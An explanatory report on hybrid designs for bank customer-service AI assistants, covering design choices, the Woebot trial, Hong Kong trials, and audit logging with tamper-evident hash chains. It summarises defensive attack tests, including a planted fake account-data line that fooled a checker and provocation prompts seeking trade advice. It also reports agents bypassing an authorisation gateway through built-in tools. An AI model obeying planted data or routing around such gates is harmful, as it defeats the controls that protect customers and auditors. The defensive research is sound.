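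Critics reply that principles don't tell a bank how much evidence is enough. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports dropping the 2011 framework for language models, because applying it rigidly had slowed careful deployment, but objects to leaving nothing in its place. It predicts that examiners will still ask, on grounds of safety and soundness, how a bank monitors and tests generative AI and who challenges the results. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office had found the 2011 guidance to be a rule in substance despite its label. The comparison with the 2011 guidance is imperfect, because the 2026 text expressly rules out criticism for non-compliance. The prediction about examiners has held up better, since the OCC's November framework includes components on testing, monitoring and independent challenge.

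Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that regulators have signalled that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance, and that banks must face its risks regardless. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. The senator was concerned about AI-enabled risk in general, but the point also applies to assistants, because an examiner who finds a weak control needs a way to make the bank fix it.

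Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with actual results, is a good test of the disagreement. A bank can check a credit model's prediction without relying on anyone's judgement, because the borrower either repays or defaults. A chat reply has no such outcome, so someone has to read it and decide whether it was right, complete and clear, and two careful reviewers may disagree about "You have 13 months". The principle still applies, but the bank has to decide who judges the replies, how many they read and what error rate it will accept. Defenders of the existing approach can fairly answer that the April guidance also leaves performance thresholds to the bank for ordinary models. But validators have had decades to agree on what a good credit model looks like, and they have no comparable tradition for conversations.

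Those who favour principles seem right about which questions to ask, and the critics seem right that banks have little guidance for answering them. This is hardest on smaller banks. Many buy an assistant from a supplier, which may withhold its code, data and methods, according to the April guidance. A large bank can set its own error threshold and employ people to defend it, but a bank with 40 branches will probably rely on the supplier's test results. It should therefore secure the right to see those results, and to run its own tests, before it signs the contract.

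## Decide which choices the model may make

A bank needs less evidence about a model that makes fewer decisions. In a hybrid assistant, which is part scripted and part generative, written code or approved text determines some decisions and a language model makes the rest. The five main hybrid designs, from least to most freedom for the model, let it identify the customer's request, select an approved reply, reword approved text, compose an answer from documents, or plan the response and call tools.

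To compare them, suppose a UK customer writes, "There's £42 gone to a shop I've never heard of. How long have I got to report it?" The £42 was a debit card payment that left the account on 12 November 2026, so the customer must report it without undue delay, and by 12 December 2027 at the latest.

### Identify the request

In the most restricted design, the model only turns the message into a few labelled values. The request is "reporting deadline", the problem is "unrecognised payment" and the amount is £42. Ordinary code then finds the payment, identifies it as a debit card payment, adds 13 months to the debit date and completes an approved reply: "Tell us as soon as you notice the payment, and in any case by 12 December 2027." If the account shows two payments of £42, the code prompts the customer to choose one. If the model returns a label that isn't on the bank's list, the code rejects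 it and offers to connect the customer to a person.

Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo, works this way, according to VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo’s AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions*. The bank's own systems transcribe speech, detect personal details with a small language model and replace them with stand-ins before calling Google's Gemini Flash 2.0. Gemini then extracts the intent and details such as the type of account. Chintan Mehta, the bank's chief information officer, told VentureBeat that Gemini does nothing else, and that the bank's systems do all the calculations and restore the personal details. Fargo handled 245.4 million interactions in 2024. Wells Fargo (2026) reported more than a billion interactions between launch and March 2026, including sending money, paying bills and looking up routing numbers.

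These figures show that the design works at scale, but they don't include an error rate. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand, the model would have misread about 245,000 interactions in 2024.

Rasa, a company that makes software for building chatbots, sells a similar design called CALM. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes CALM as a system in which a language model translates the conversation into commands in a small formal language, and code carries out the business logic. For the card message, the commands might be "start the unrecognised-payment procedure" and "set the amount to £42". If the customer then writes "sorry, it was £24", another command can correct the amount without restarting the procedure.

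Bocklisch and colleagues found that chatbots built this way took much less effort to develop than ones with a conventional intent classifier, and handled complex conversations that the older kind could not. Because the researchers work for Rasa, a buyer should repeat the comparison on its own conversations. *ADL* (2025), a paper on a different language for building chatbots, notes that CALM requires developers to define every procedure, reply and conversation state explicitly. The paper's example is a Rasa demonstration bot for retail banking that transfers money, manages payees and blocks cards.

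Approved wording survives in full, because the model never writes to the customer. Coverage and traceable cause survive in part, as they do for a retrieval-template bot. Repeatability and change control depend on who runs the model. If a supplier updates it, the same message may start a different procedure the next day, even if the bank has not changed the script. A complete record needs little extra logging, mainly of the original message, the masked version the model received and the values it returned.

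Customers can use their own words and give several details at once. The typical failure is that the model misreads what a customer says and no later step corrects the mistake. For example, it might put the customer with the gym dispute into the fraud procedure.

### Select an approved reply

The model can also choose the reply from a numbered list. In the card example, the list might contain one reply about debit cards, one about credit cards and one about disputes with shops. The customer hasn't said which card they used. In the previous design, code would have looked this up, but here the model may pick the debit reply because it looks like the closest match. Code can check that the chosen number is on the list, but not that the reply fits. A bank can reduce the harm from a wrong choice by writing replies that are also true in similar cases, such as a single reply that covers both types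 of card.

Bank of America's assistant, Erica, is the best-documented example, although the bank has avoided large language models for it and uses older techniques to classify messages. Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) describes a library of more than 700 responses and over 75,000 updates since the 2018 launch, or about 30 a day. Some updates may have changed the wording of a response, which a lawyer needs to check, and others the classifier, which needs to be tested again on a set of messages.

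Erica often leaves the final selection to the customer. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* reports that about 40% of the time, customers start by typing a question, then pick the most relevant entry from a list of common ones. If nothing fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers to connect the customer with a person. This adds a tap, but it lets the customer catch a wrong classification before it produces a wrong answer. For transactions, Erica works more like the previous design. When a customer types a request to send Jorge $20 for lunch, Erica fills in the payment form and the customer confirms it.

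Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, told American Banker that a large language model would be overkill for short questions. He added that even a model that avoids invented answers 98% of the time is not good enough, because a bank can't be wrong 2% of the time. In another American Banker interview, he described the aim as "a predictable response to a client".

The 98% figure is a weak basis for choosing between the designs, because models have improved since the interview and selection makes errors too. Bank of America says that more than 98% of Erica's users find the information they need, so up to 2% may not, and the bank doesn't explain how it measures this. The kind of error each design makes is a better argument for approved replies. When Erica picks the wrong reply, the customer gets a sentence that the bank has reviewed and that is true of some other situation. A reviewer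 can find such errors by comparing each message with its reply. A generated sentence can be false for every customer, and to check it, a reviewer first has to work out the correct answer.

Steven Ramirez, a consultant interviewed by American Banker, says that a bank can validate the kinds of model Erica uses, track changes in their behaviour and be almost sure of repeatable results, but he concedes that a more rigid system copes less well with situations it has never seen. A bank can add answers to the library to cover more situations, but someone then has to maintain them. Ask Merrill, a version of Erica for Bank of America's wealth management staff, has about 10,000 answers, which the bank refreshes every year, or more often where needed.

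With an in-house classifier, this design is a retrieval-template bot and has the same properties. Using a hosted language model instead weakens repeatability and change control, as in the previous design. Customers can get answers to many more questions than a bank could afford to write procedures for. The design typically fails by giving an approved reply that answers a slightly different question.

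### Reword approved text

Approved replies can sound stiff, and a worried customer gets the same one as a curious customer. In the third design, code or a classifier selects the approved reply and a language model adapts it. The customer might receive, "I'm sorry about the £42 payment. Please report it as soon as you can, and by 12 December 2027 at the latest." The model could also shorten the reply, simplify it or translate it into Polish.

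The model could equally write, "Don't worry, you have until 12 December 2027." The date is correct, but the sentence drops the instruction to report promptly and suggests there is no hurry. Rewording typically fails by leaving out or softening a condition.

A simple defence against this is to have the model write the opening sentence and code add the approved sentence word for word, so that the part with legal consequences keeps its approved wording. Placeholders can protect facts in a similar way. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* reports that one bank in Hong Kong's trials found that product and service names in its training data were causing errors. The bank trained the model to write tags instead, so that software could fill in current information from a database. In the card example, the model would write a tag for the deadline, and software would fill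 in the date.

The rest of the reply is no longer guaranteed to use approved wording. Investigators can still trace causes fairly well, because they can compare the approved text with the message the customer received. Coverage includes the approved texts but not the ways a model might reword them. Repeatability and change control now concern the wording as well as the choice of reply, and a complete record requires the same fuller logging as other generated text.

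### The Woebot trial

A randomised trial in healthcare tested generated wording inside a fixed conversation. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues compared two versions of Woebot, a chatbot that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. One version was rules-based, and the other used language models for parts of the same programme. Both asked how the user felt, then led them either to an exercise on challenging negative thoughts or to a gratitude journal. People had designed the steps in the generative version, but its language models had more freedom than if they had only reworded approved sentences.

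In October 2023, an outside research firm recruited 160 adults across the US. It randomly assigned 81 to use the generative version and 79 to use the rules-based one for two weeks, without telling them which they had. The trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

Software checked every message between participants and the model. A classifier screened every typed message for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the app offered helplines and sent nothing to the model. Another classifier caught off-topic messages, including attempts to override the app's instructions. The prompt prohibited diagnoses, medical advice and offensive language. Microsoft's content filter and Woebot's own code then checked each reply for harmful content, banned words and the correct format.

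| Measure | Rules-based version | Generative version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, on a scale from 8 to 32 | 24 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot after two weeks, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems it understood correctly, according to the user | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Days of use | 9 | 10 |
| Sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 342 | 267 |
| More comfortable with AI in mental health afterwards | 66% | 62% |

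The generative version understood users' messages much better, but users were no more satisfied with it and exchanged about a fifth fewer messages with it. Campellone and colleagues suggest that it may have been more efficient, but the data don't rule out that people were less interested in talking to it. The results probably weren't driven by users knowing which version they had. In the generative group, 66% identified their version correctly, compared with 34% in the rules-based group, as would be expected if about two-thirds of each group guessed "generative".

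After the trial, two members of the study team read all 2,207 generated replies and found no medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions. The true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 740 at 95% confidence, and higher if failures tend to cluster in replies to the same person. There were no serious adverse events, and no adverse events of any kind were related to the app.

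The reviewers considered four replies undesirable even though they broke no rule. Three were Spanish replies to one user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. The app replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That is a poor reply for a mental-health app to give someone who may have a drinking problem, but it passed because the reviewers' rules didn't cover it. A 100% score on a list of prohibitions shows only that the assistant avoided what was on the list.

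The trial was too small to establish differences between the versions, did not measure whether anyone's symptoms improved and lasted only two weeks. Woebot Health paid for it, employed all 15 authors and had its own staff judge the replies. The main model, text-davinci-003, is long out of date, so the layered checks are a more useful guide today than the failure rate. (Woebot Health has since closed its app, for reasons covered in "Add up the cost".)

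### Compose an answer from documents

In the fourth design, the model has no approved reply to start from and writes its answer from retrieved documents. For the £42 payment, it might write, "Tell us as soon as you notice the payment, and no later than 13 months after it left your account. You can report it in the app now." This design helps when the customer then asks, "I was in hospital for two months, does that count against me?" A script probably has no branch for this question, but the model can combine the policy on delay with what the customer has said, or pass the case to a person.

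The same ability causes the typical failure, in which the model combines passages that don't belong together. It might take the 13 months from the debit-card page and the starting point from a page about statement errors, then write "13 months from the date of your statement". Both parts come from the bank's documents, but the combined statement is false.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has published the most detailed account of banks trying this design. In the first round of its supervised test environment (sandbox) for generative AI, ten banks and four technology partners worked on 15 uses chosen from more than 40 proposals. Only some of these uses served customers. The HKMA reports that banks generally found that prompts alone were not enough to get consistently good output. Small changes in a prompt could alter the answer, and the banks struggled to work out why a prompt worked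 one time and not another.

One bank compared prompting and training as ways to get a model to write reports of suspected money laundering. It scored the generated reports from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with reports experts had written. The score stayed below 0.02 with better prompts and worked examples, but exceeded 0.86 after the bank trained the model on 1,000 annotated reports. Overlap in wording is a poor test of a short customer answer, where a single missing phrase can matter.

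For customer chatbots, the banks combined several controls. One bank's website chatbot had instructions to consult the bank's document store before every answer, check its answer against what it found there and decline questions outside a defined scope. Some chatbots cited the document and paragraph behind each answer, and one offered a button that displayed the exact paragraph. Such citations partly restore traceable cause, especially if code, rather than the model, attaches the link. They do not prove that the paragraph supports the answer, since a chatbot could misquote a deadline and still link to the correct policy.

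Another bank reduced randomness by setting the temperature between 0.1 and 0.3 and limiting the model to a small set of likely next words. In the earlier example of wrong deadlines, a temperature of 0.2 would cut the error rate from one in six to about one in 22,000. But this helps only if the correct figure has the highest score. If the search returns the credit-card page and a wrong answer scores highest, a low temperature makes the assistant give that answer more consistently.

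One bank trained the knowledge into its model. Its staff manually collected questions and answers in English from the bank's public website. After an early trial showed uneven performance across languages, the bank produced Traditional and Simplified Chinese versions from the English set and added material wherever tests exposed gaps. HKMA notes that training captures a fixed snapshot of knowledge, whereas retrieval can use updated documents. Training is also worse for an auditor, because an investigator has no retrieved passage to inspect and the bank has to retrain the model if the deadline changes.

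One bank instead narrowed the model's job. It split the writing of fraud-investigation reports into two steps, extracting the facts and generating the report, and used generative AI mainly for extraction, where it expected more consistent output. This brings the work closer to the most restricted design.

The trials are better evidence of which methods banks found practical than of how safe the results were. HKMA lists "hallucination rate", the share of answers with invented or unverifiable content, as a measure for chatbots but publishes no such rate for any of them. It reports that users rated 86% of outputs favourably, but users can rate an incorrect answer favourably. The regulator also wants banks to adopt the technology, and the report's tone reflects this. A second round followed, with trials due to start in early 2026, according to HKMA (2025).

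Some firms show the model's suggestions to an employee, who decides what to tell the customer. Bank of America (2026) has added generative AI to EricaAssist, a tool that more than 18,000 employees use when serving clients. It offers guidance in under three seconds, and the bank says it shortens calls by nearly a minute on average. Employees can reject bad suggestions, but they have little time during a live call to check whether a plausible one is right. An auditor would need a record of both the suggestion and what the employee told the customer.

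This design has the weaknesses of any generative assistant, except that citations make the cause of an answer easier to trace. Change control now has to cover the documents, the search program and the prompt as well as the model.

### Moving fixed behaviour into code

A bank can recover some of these losses by controlling which facts enter an answer. *From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes rebuilding an assistant that briefs investors on 25 listed Korean companies. Open-ended retrieval was replaced with 113 short statements, each linked to a company and a source document. Code identifies the company, selects the relevant statements and records each step. The model phrases the answer, and code checks it before the reader sees it. If the answer fails the check, the software sends a template answer that doesn't use the model.

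For the card deadline, a bank would need two such statements: customers must report the payment as soon as they notice it, and they must report it within 13 months of the debit date. The bank could then require both in every answer about a debit card.

Ahn and Kim first tested the checks themselves by breaking a valid answer record in seven ways, such as by removing a required statement or replacing a source link with a dead one. The appropriate check caught each fault. They then ran 30 questions three times on each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), for 270 runs in all. The five checks that the code enforced passed every time. These covered:

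- a complete record of how the software assembled the answer
- source links attached to the answer
- suitable follow-up questions
- no internal data in the visible text
- no advice to buy or sell

This result is less surprising because code writes the record, attaches the links and generates the follow-up questions. Changing the model is therefore unlikely to break those three, and only the last two checks test the text the model writes.

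The parts that the model composed did worse, with 72 of the 270 runs failing at least one check. Eighteen runs lacked references to statements the answer should have used, and 20 lacked required elements in the visible text. The share of runs that passed every check ranged from 66% for Gemini to 86% for GPT-4.1 mini. Only 36 runs triggered the template answer, so at least 36 of the failures got past the check that decides whether to use the template and were found only in the later evaluation. Those failures are the most worrying for a bank, because an answer that omits "as soon as you notice" would be among them.

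The checks did not test whether the 113 statements were true or whether the briefings were good investment analysis. If someone had entered a wrong deadline in a bank's version, the assistant could have repeated it 270 times with a valid source link and still passed every check. People still have to approve the facts, but they can review 113 statements in an afternoon or two, while nobody could review every possible answer.

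Ahn and Kim also compared three ways of enforcing the same rules on Claude Sonnet 4, with 120 runs each. Thirty of each 120 runs were attempts to provoke a violation by asking for a recommendation to buy or sell, or for internal records. When the rules were only in the prompt, all 30 attempts produced a violation. With the checks in code, none did, and all 120 runs gave a usable answer. A separate filter after the model also stopped every violation, but it blocked 28 of the 30 attempts outright and refused 4 of the 90 ordinary questions.

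The researchers built the filter for the comparison, and the provocations came from only two templates, so the result is weak evidence about commercial guardrails. The finding that prompts alone failed is more convincing because it matches what the Hong Kong banks found separately. A bank should use prompt instructions to improve answers, and enforce in code any rule it has to guarantee.

### Plan the response and call tools

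In the last design, the model also chooses what to do next. For the £42 message, it might request a list of recent payments, find the one in question and look up the card type. It might then ask whether the customer still has the card, request a block and open a dispute. Each request goes to code that allows or refuses it. The bank might allow lookups on the customer's own accounts, require a tap on "Confirm" before blocking a card or opening a dispute, and never allow refunds.

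This lets the bank test every rule on the assistant's actions again, though not everything the assistant might say. Suppose the rule for each tool depends on three yes/no conditions: the customer has logged in, the account or card is theirs, and they have confirmed the action. That gives eight combinations per tool, so 32 tests cover every decision the code can make about the four tools in the card example, whatever the customer types. But the model still chooses which tools to call and in what order, and with four tools and up to six calls there are already 5,460 possible sequences. The bank can therefore prove that the assistant cannot issue a refund, but not that it will open a dispute whenever it should.

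An action can also pass every rule and still be wrong. The assistant might block the wrong debit card because the customer owns both cards and confirmed without reading the last four digits. It might discuss the deadline but never open a dispute, or announce a dispute that doesn't exist. To prevent false announcements, code can write the confirmation itself, using the reference number that the dispute system returns. Catching missed disputes requires a separate program that opens a case whenever a message looks like a fraud report, without waiting for the model.

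Customers gain the most from this design, because one conversation can secure the card, start the claim and order a replacement. People wrote the rules on actions, so those rules can have full change control and a traceable cause. The replies have the same weaknesses as other generated text. The record must also show whether the code allowed or refused each tool call.

Public examples are mostly pilots or internal projects. A Hong Kong government announcement describes a new sandbox round on AI agents, with tests of customer onboarding, payments, insurance claims and customer interactions from start to finish. An insurer could use such an agent to collect details of a burst pipe and open the claim, while code ensures that only a person can decide on cover. MPFA (2026), from Hong Kong's pensions regulator, lists a real-time AI judge for a chatbot among its example uses. The section "Check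 answers while the assistant is running" covers how accurate such judges are. VentureBeat reports that Wells Fargo has used a network of agents to retrieve and re-examine 15 years of archived loan documents, with a person reviewing the final output.

Banks are more cautious about outside AI agents. Four of the largest US banks let these agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A bank can apply the same distinction between reading and acting to its own assistant.

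The bank also has to record whose instructions the assistant followed. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* holds customers responsible for the actions of anyone they have given access, including actions taken through the bank's AI tools. If a customer has given his daughter access and she asks the assistant to pay a bill, the log should show that the request came from her login.

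### Use different designs for different requests

A firm can use different designs for different tasks. A bank could let the model compose answers about using a card abroad, but have it only identify the request when a customer reports fraud. A clinic could let the model word appointment reminders freely, but have code transfer anyone who mentions chest pain to a person. Most banks have been cautious about the freer designs. In an earlier survey by American Banker, only 23% of banks that had deployed generative AI used it to communicate directly with customers.

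The system still has to sort the requests, usually with another trained classifier. If the classifier mistakes a fraud report for a general question, the customer gets the freest design when the bank wanted the strictest. The bank can reduce this risk by sending doubtful messages to the stricter design and by adding a few keyword rules, so that "stolen" or "don't recognise" always starts the fraud procedure. Some customers will then see the fraud menu when they only wanted to know a shop's trading name, but this is a much smaller error than a missed fraud report.

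| What the model does | Properties that survive | Properties that survive in part | What customers gain | Typical failure | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifies the request** | Approved wording; complete record, with modest logging | Coverage, repeatability, traceable cause, change control | They can use their own words | Starts the wrong procedure | Fargo |
| **Selects an approved reply** | Approved wording; complete record, with modest logging | Coverage, repeatability, traceable cause, change control | Answers to more questions | Sends an approved reply to a different question | Erica, with older AI |
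| **Rewords approved text** | None in full | Approved wording, for fixed sentences; coverage, of the source texts; traceable cause | Replies that fit their situation and language | Drops or softens a condition | Woebot's trial version, a near match |
| **Composes from documents** | None in full | Traceable cause, to the passages supplied | Answers that nobody wrote in advance | Combines passages that don't belong together | Hong Kong bank trials; EricaAssist, for staff |
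| **Plans and calls tools** | None in full | Coverage, traceable cause and change control, for permissions | A problem solved in one conversation | Takes a permitted but wrong action, or omits a necessary one | Hong Kong agent pilots |

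## Keep a record that can settle a dispute

Suppose the customer with the £42 payment reports it on 3 January 2028, and the bank refuses a refund because the deadline passed on 12 December 2027. The customer complains that the assistant told him he had 13 months from the date of his statement, 5 December 2026. By that count, he reported the payment two days before the deadline.

If a scripted bot had sent that sentence, the bank could settle nearly every question about it with a transcript and the version of the script. It could also list every other customer who reached the same branch of the script.

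If a generative assistant wrote the sentence, the transcript still shows what the customer read, which may be enough for an ombudsman to decide the complaint. It doesn't show whether the search returned the wrong page, whether someone had changed the assistant's instructions that week, or whether a guardrail checked the date and let it through. The bank could compensate this customer and still not know how many others got the same answer.

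### What to log

To answer those questions, the bank needs at least the following for each reply.

| What to record | In the card example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, its settings and its standing instructions | Instructions version 41, temperature 0.2 | Whether the bank had approved the configuration that replied |
| Retrieved passages, with the version of each document | Two paragraphs, one about debit cards and one about statement errors | Whether the model had the correct rule in its prompt |
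| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Look up the £42 payment; result: debit card, 12 November 2026 | Whether the model had the correct facts |
| Guardrail decisions | Deadline check, version 6: passed | Why a wrong sentence reached the customer |
| Retries and failed attempts | Dispute system timed out, then accepted the second request | Whether the assistant acted twice, or not at all |
| Approvals | Customer tapped "Confirm" to block the card ending 4471 | Whether anyone authorised the action |
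| Text shown | The reply as it appeared on screen, with the time | What the customer relied on |

The text a customer sees can differ from the text the model wrote. Code may have filled in a date, or a guardrail may have replaced a sentence. Some apps display words as the model generates them, so a customer can read a sentence before a check removes it.

It also helps to record what the model proposed separately from what happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that stores eight kinds of information about each action. Three are the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the effect of that command. If the model proposed opening a dispute and the command ran but the dispute system returned an error, the log would show that "I've opened a dispute for you" was false. The other five are the guardrail verdicts,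 any human approval, the sources in the prompt, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task.

The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, because its form varies between models and a supplier's contract may forbid logging it. (Even a full log would not reveal the model's reasons, as "Investigate a wrong answer and put it right" explains.)

### Five conditions for an audit

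*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions a system must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on something it did. An auditor might need to reach such a verdict if, for example, a customer with two cards complains that the assistant blocked the wrong one while she was abroad.

Action recoverability means that the log contains every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry showing that a card was blocked is of little use without the card number. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of actions in the log and the share of necessary fields in each entry. A log could include every action but only 20% of the necessary fields.

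Lifecycle coverage means recording the stages around an action, such as refusals, retries and handovers. For example, the assistant may try to block one card, be refused because the customer hasn't confirmed, and then try the other. If the log omits the refusal, the second attempt looks like an ordinary request.

Policy checkability means software can tell from the log whether the assistant followed a given rule. Responsibility attribution means the auditor can trace a request from the person who made it, through the assistant and its tools, to the system that carried it out. In this case the customer may have picked the wrong card, the model may have filled in the wrong number, or a supplier's software may have mixed up the two accounts. Evidence integrity means the auditor can tell whether anyone has changed the record since it was made. The other four conditions depend on it, because even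 a complete log can't be trusted if someone could have rewritten it unnoticed.

Nian and colleagues argue that each condition can fail while the others hold, so none is redundant. They don't formally prove that five are enough, or explain what score is good enough for a particular firm. Their framework covers only rules that software can check mechanically, such as "block a card only after the customer confirms". It suits an assistant's actions better than its wording, which a person still has to judge.

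### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Checking a rule against a log can find that the assistant complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log lacks the information to decide. Nian and colleagues show that if checking a rule requires a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable however many entries the log holds.

The card assistant has four rules: look up only the customer's own accounts, block a card only after the customer confirms, open a dispute only after the customer confirms, and never issue a refund. Suppose the log records the time, the customer, the tool, its arguments and its result, but not the tap on "Confirm". For the customer stranded abroad, the log shows that the assistant successfully blocked the card ending 4471 at 14:03, but not whether she had confirmed a block on that card. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the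 assistant broke the rule. The rule on disputes has the same problem, so the bank can check only two of the four rules. Even if the log records 50,000 blocks, the bank can't use it to show that a customer confirmed any of them.

Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep. It follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule, which requires every field to be present. In practice, an auditor can sometimes reach a verdict even when a field is missing. If blocking a card requires both a login and a confirmation, an auditor whose log omits confirmations can still prove a violation when the customer wasn't logged in. But the auditor can never prove compliance from that log, which is what the bank will usually want.

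A blank confirmation field is ambiguous too, because it can mean that nobody confirmed or that the software failed to record the confirmation. The bank should have the software write "no confirmation requested" when that is the case. If someone does confirm, the entry should identify the person, the card, the time and the exact question on the screen, because "Block card ending 4471?" is much better evidence of what they agreed to than "Continue?"

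Public test data for AI agents has the same gap. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran a rule-checking program over recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers try to misdirect agents. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, so rules of the form "no payment without an earlier approval" flagged every payment. On the banking tasks, five such rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of legitimate runs, a result that a simple list of risky actions would have matched.

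In those tests, the simulated user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so adding a field wouldn't have fixed them. In a different test set, where customer-service agents have to ask before changing a booking or an order, the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. The bank therefore has to build a confirmation step into the conversation before it can log the customer's confirmation.

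Kekatos and colleagues also found that a checker can give the wrong result if the log doesn't link each tool result to the request it answers. One of their rules flagged transfers to payees who had never appeared in the account data. When the researchers planted a line that looked like account data and named the attacker, 94% of the 403 banking runs that the rule had previously flagged passed. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and the rule caught as many attacks as before.

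### Protect the record from the firm that keeps it

A bank under examination usually keeps its own log and may have a reason to alter it. If the customer abroad never confirmed the block, changing a single entry from "none" to "confirmed" would win the bank's case. Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection, from weakest to strongest, as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed.

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks edits and deletions, so ordinary staff can't alter the record. An administrator who can switch the restriction off could still edit an entry without leaving any trace in the log.

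A hash chain makes such an edit visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. For each new entry $e_i$, the software computes a fingerprint $h_i$ from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two texts. If entry 57 records the block and someone changes "none" to "confirmed", the entry no longer matches its fingerprint $h_{57}$. Replacing $h_{57}$ doesn't hide the change, because $h_{58}$ depends on it, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

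However, the chain doesn't expose all tampering. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test in which a signed chain exposed altered entries but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed them at the last entry. It also couldn't expose an operator who kept two versions of the log and showed a different one to each side. Worse, anyone who controls the whole log can hide a change to entry 57 by recomputing every later fingerprint.

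Signing adds a secret key, which the software uses to sign each entry or batch. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and an outsider without the secret key can't forge entries. But if the bank holds the secret key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again. The signature then proves that the bank vouches for an entry, but not that the entry's date is correct, so the top level on Nian and colleagues' scale is not enough when the dispute is with the bank.

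The remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. In *aiAuthZ*, a design for a gateway that authorises agents' actions, Kodathala (2026) likewise concedes that only a fingerprint held outside would expose a privileged user who rewrote the entire log. Suppose the bank sends its auditor a fingerprint every hour. It reveals nothing about customers, but it commits the bank to every entry so far. If the bank later rewrites entry 57, the recomputed chain won't match the auditor's fingerprint. The bank could still tamper with entries added since the last fingerprint was sent, so a shorter interval gives better protection.

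Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the fingerprints on a public blockchain. This costs an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events if the software groups events in batches of 100 and uses a cheaper secondary network. They accept that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be simpler when the parties can agree on one in advance. A bank and its regulator probably can, so few banks should need a blockchain.

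None of these methods proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that every action reached the log. Kodathala found that when agents kept their built-in tools, the model used those and bypassed the gateway. A bank should therefore compare the log with its other systems. If the card system recorded 1,204 blocks last week, the assistant's log accounts for 1,198, and staff or other channels don't explain the other six, someone should investigate them.

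### What a gate on every tool call costs

A gate that intercepts each tool call can enforce rules and write the record at the same time. The gate described in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the firm's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds a signed entry to a hash chain.

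Nian and colleagues, who include two of the gate's developers, report that it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of them. A customer wouldn't notice this delay when the model itself takes a second or more to respond. In their tests, the gate blocked all 48 attacks before they had any effect and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

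The delay is the most useful of these figures for a bank because it depends least on the choice of test cases. The developers selected the 48 attacks themselves. Even if future attacks were of the same kind, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, and attackers who study the gate may get past it more often. The harmless calls were mostly database queries, file reads and similar requests, not card blocks or disputes. If the same 1.2% of legitimate calls were stopped at a bank, an assistant making 40,000 of them a day would have 480 stopped, and someone would have to review them or customers would have to wait.

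The test also didn't show that the records are good enough for an audit, because nobody tried to reach verdicts from the log of a deployed system with known violations. The gate records which component made a call but only part of the chain behind it, so auditors can't fully attribute responsibility.

### Long conversations

A log of tool calls doesn't show mistakes made between the calls. When a conversation lasts for days, assistants often replace older messages with a summary to keep the prompt short. Suppose a customer writes on Monday, "Don't block the card before I'm home on Friday," and the summary drops this. On Wednesday the assistant offers to block the card, the customer taps "Confirm" without thinking, and every tool call in the log looks correct.

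*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes making a record each time information moves, such as when the software summarises a conversation, saves a fact to memory, passes a task to another agent or restores an earlier state. Each record shows what went in, what came out and which user instructions were still in force. The paper cites a test in which summarising software kept an average of 17% of users' constraints.

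The record also includes a count of how many times the assistant has used each approval. After a crash or a retry, software can carry out the same approved action twice, so a customer who confirmed one dispute might have two filed.

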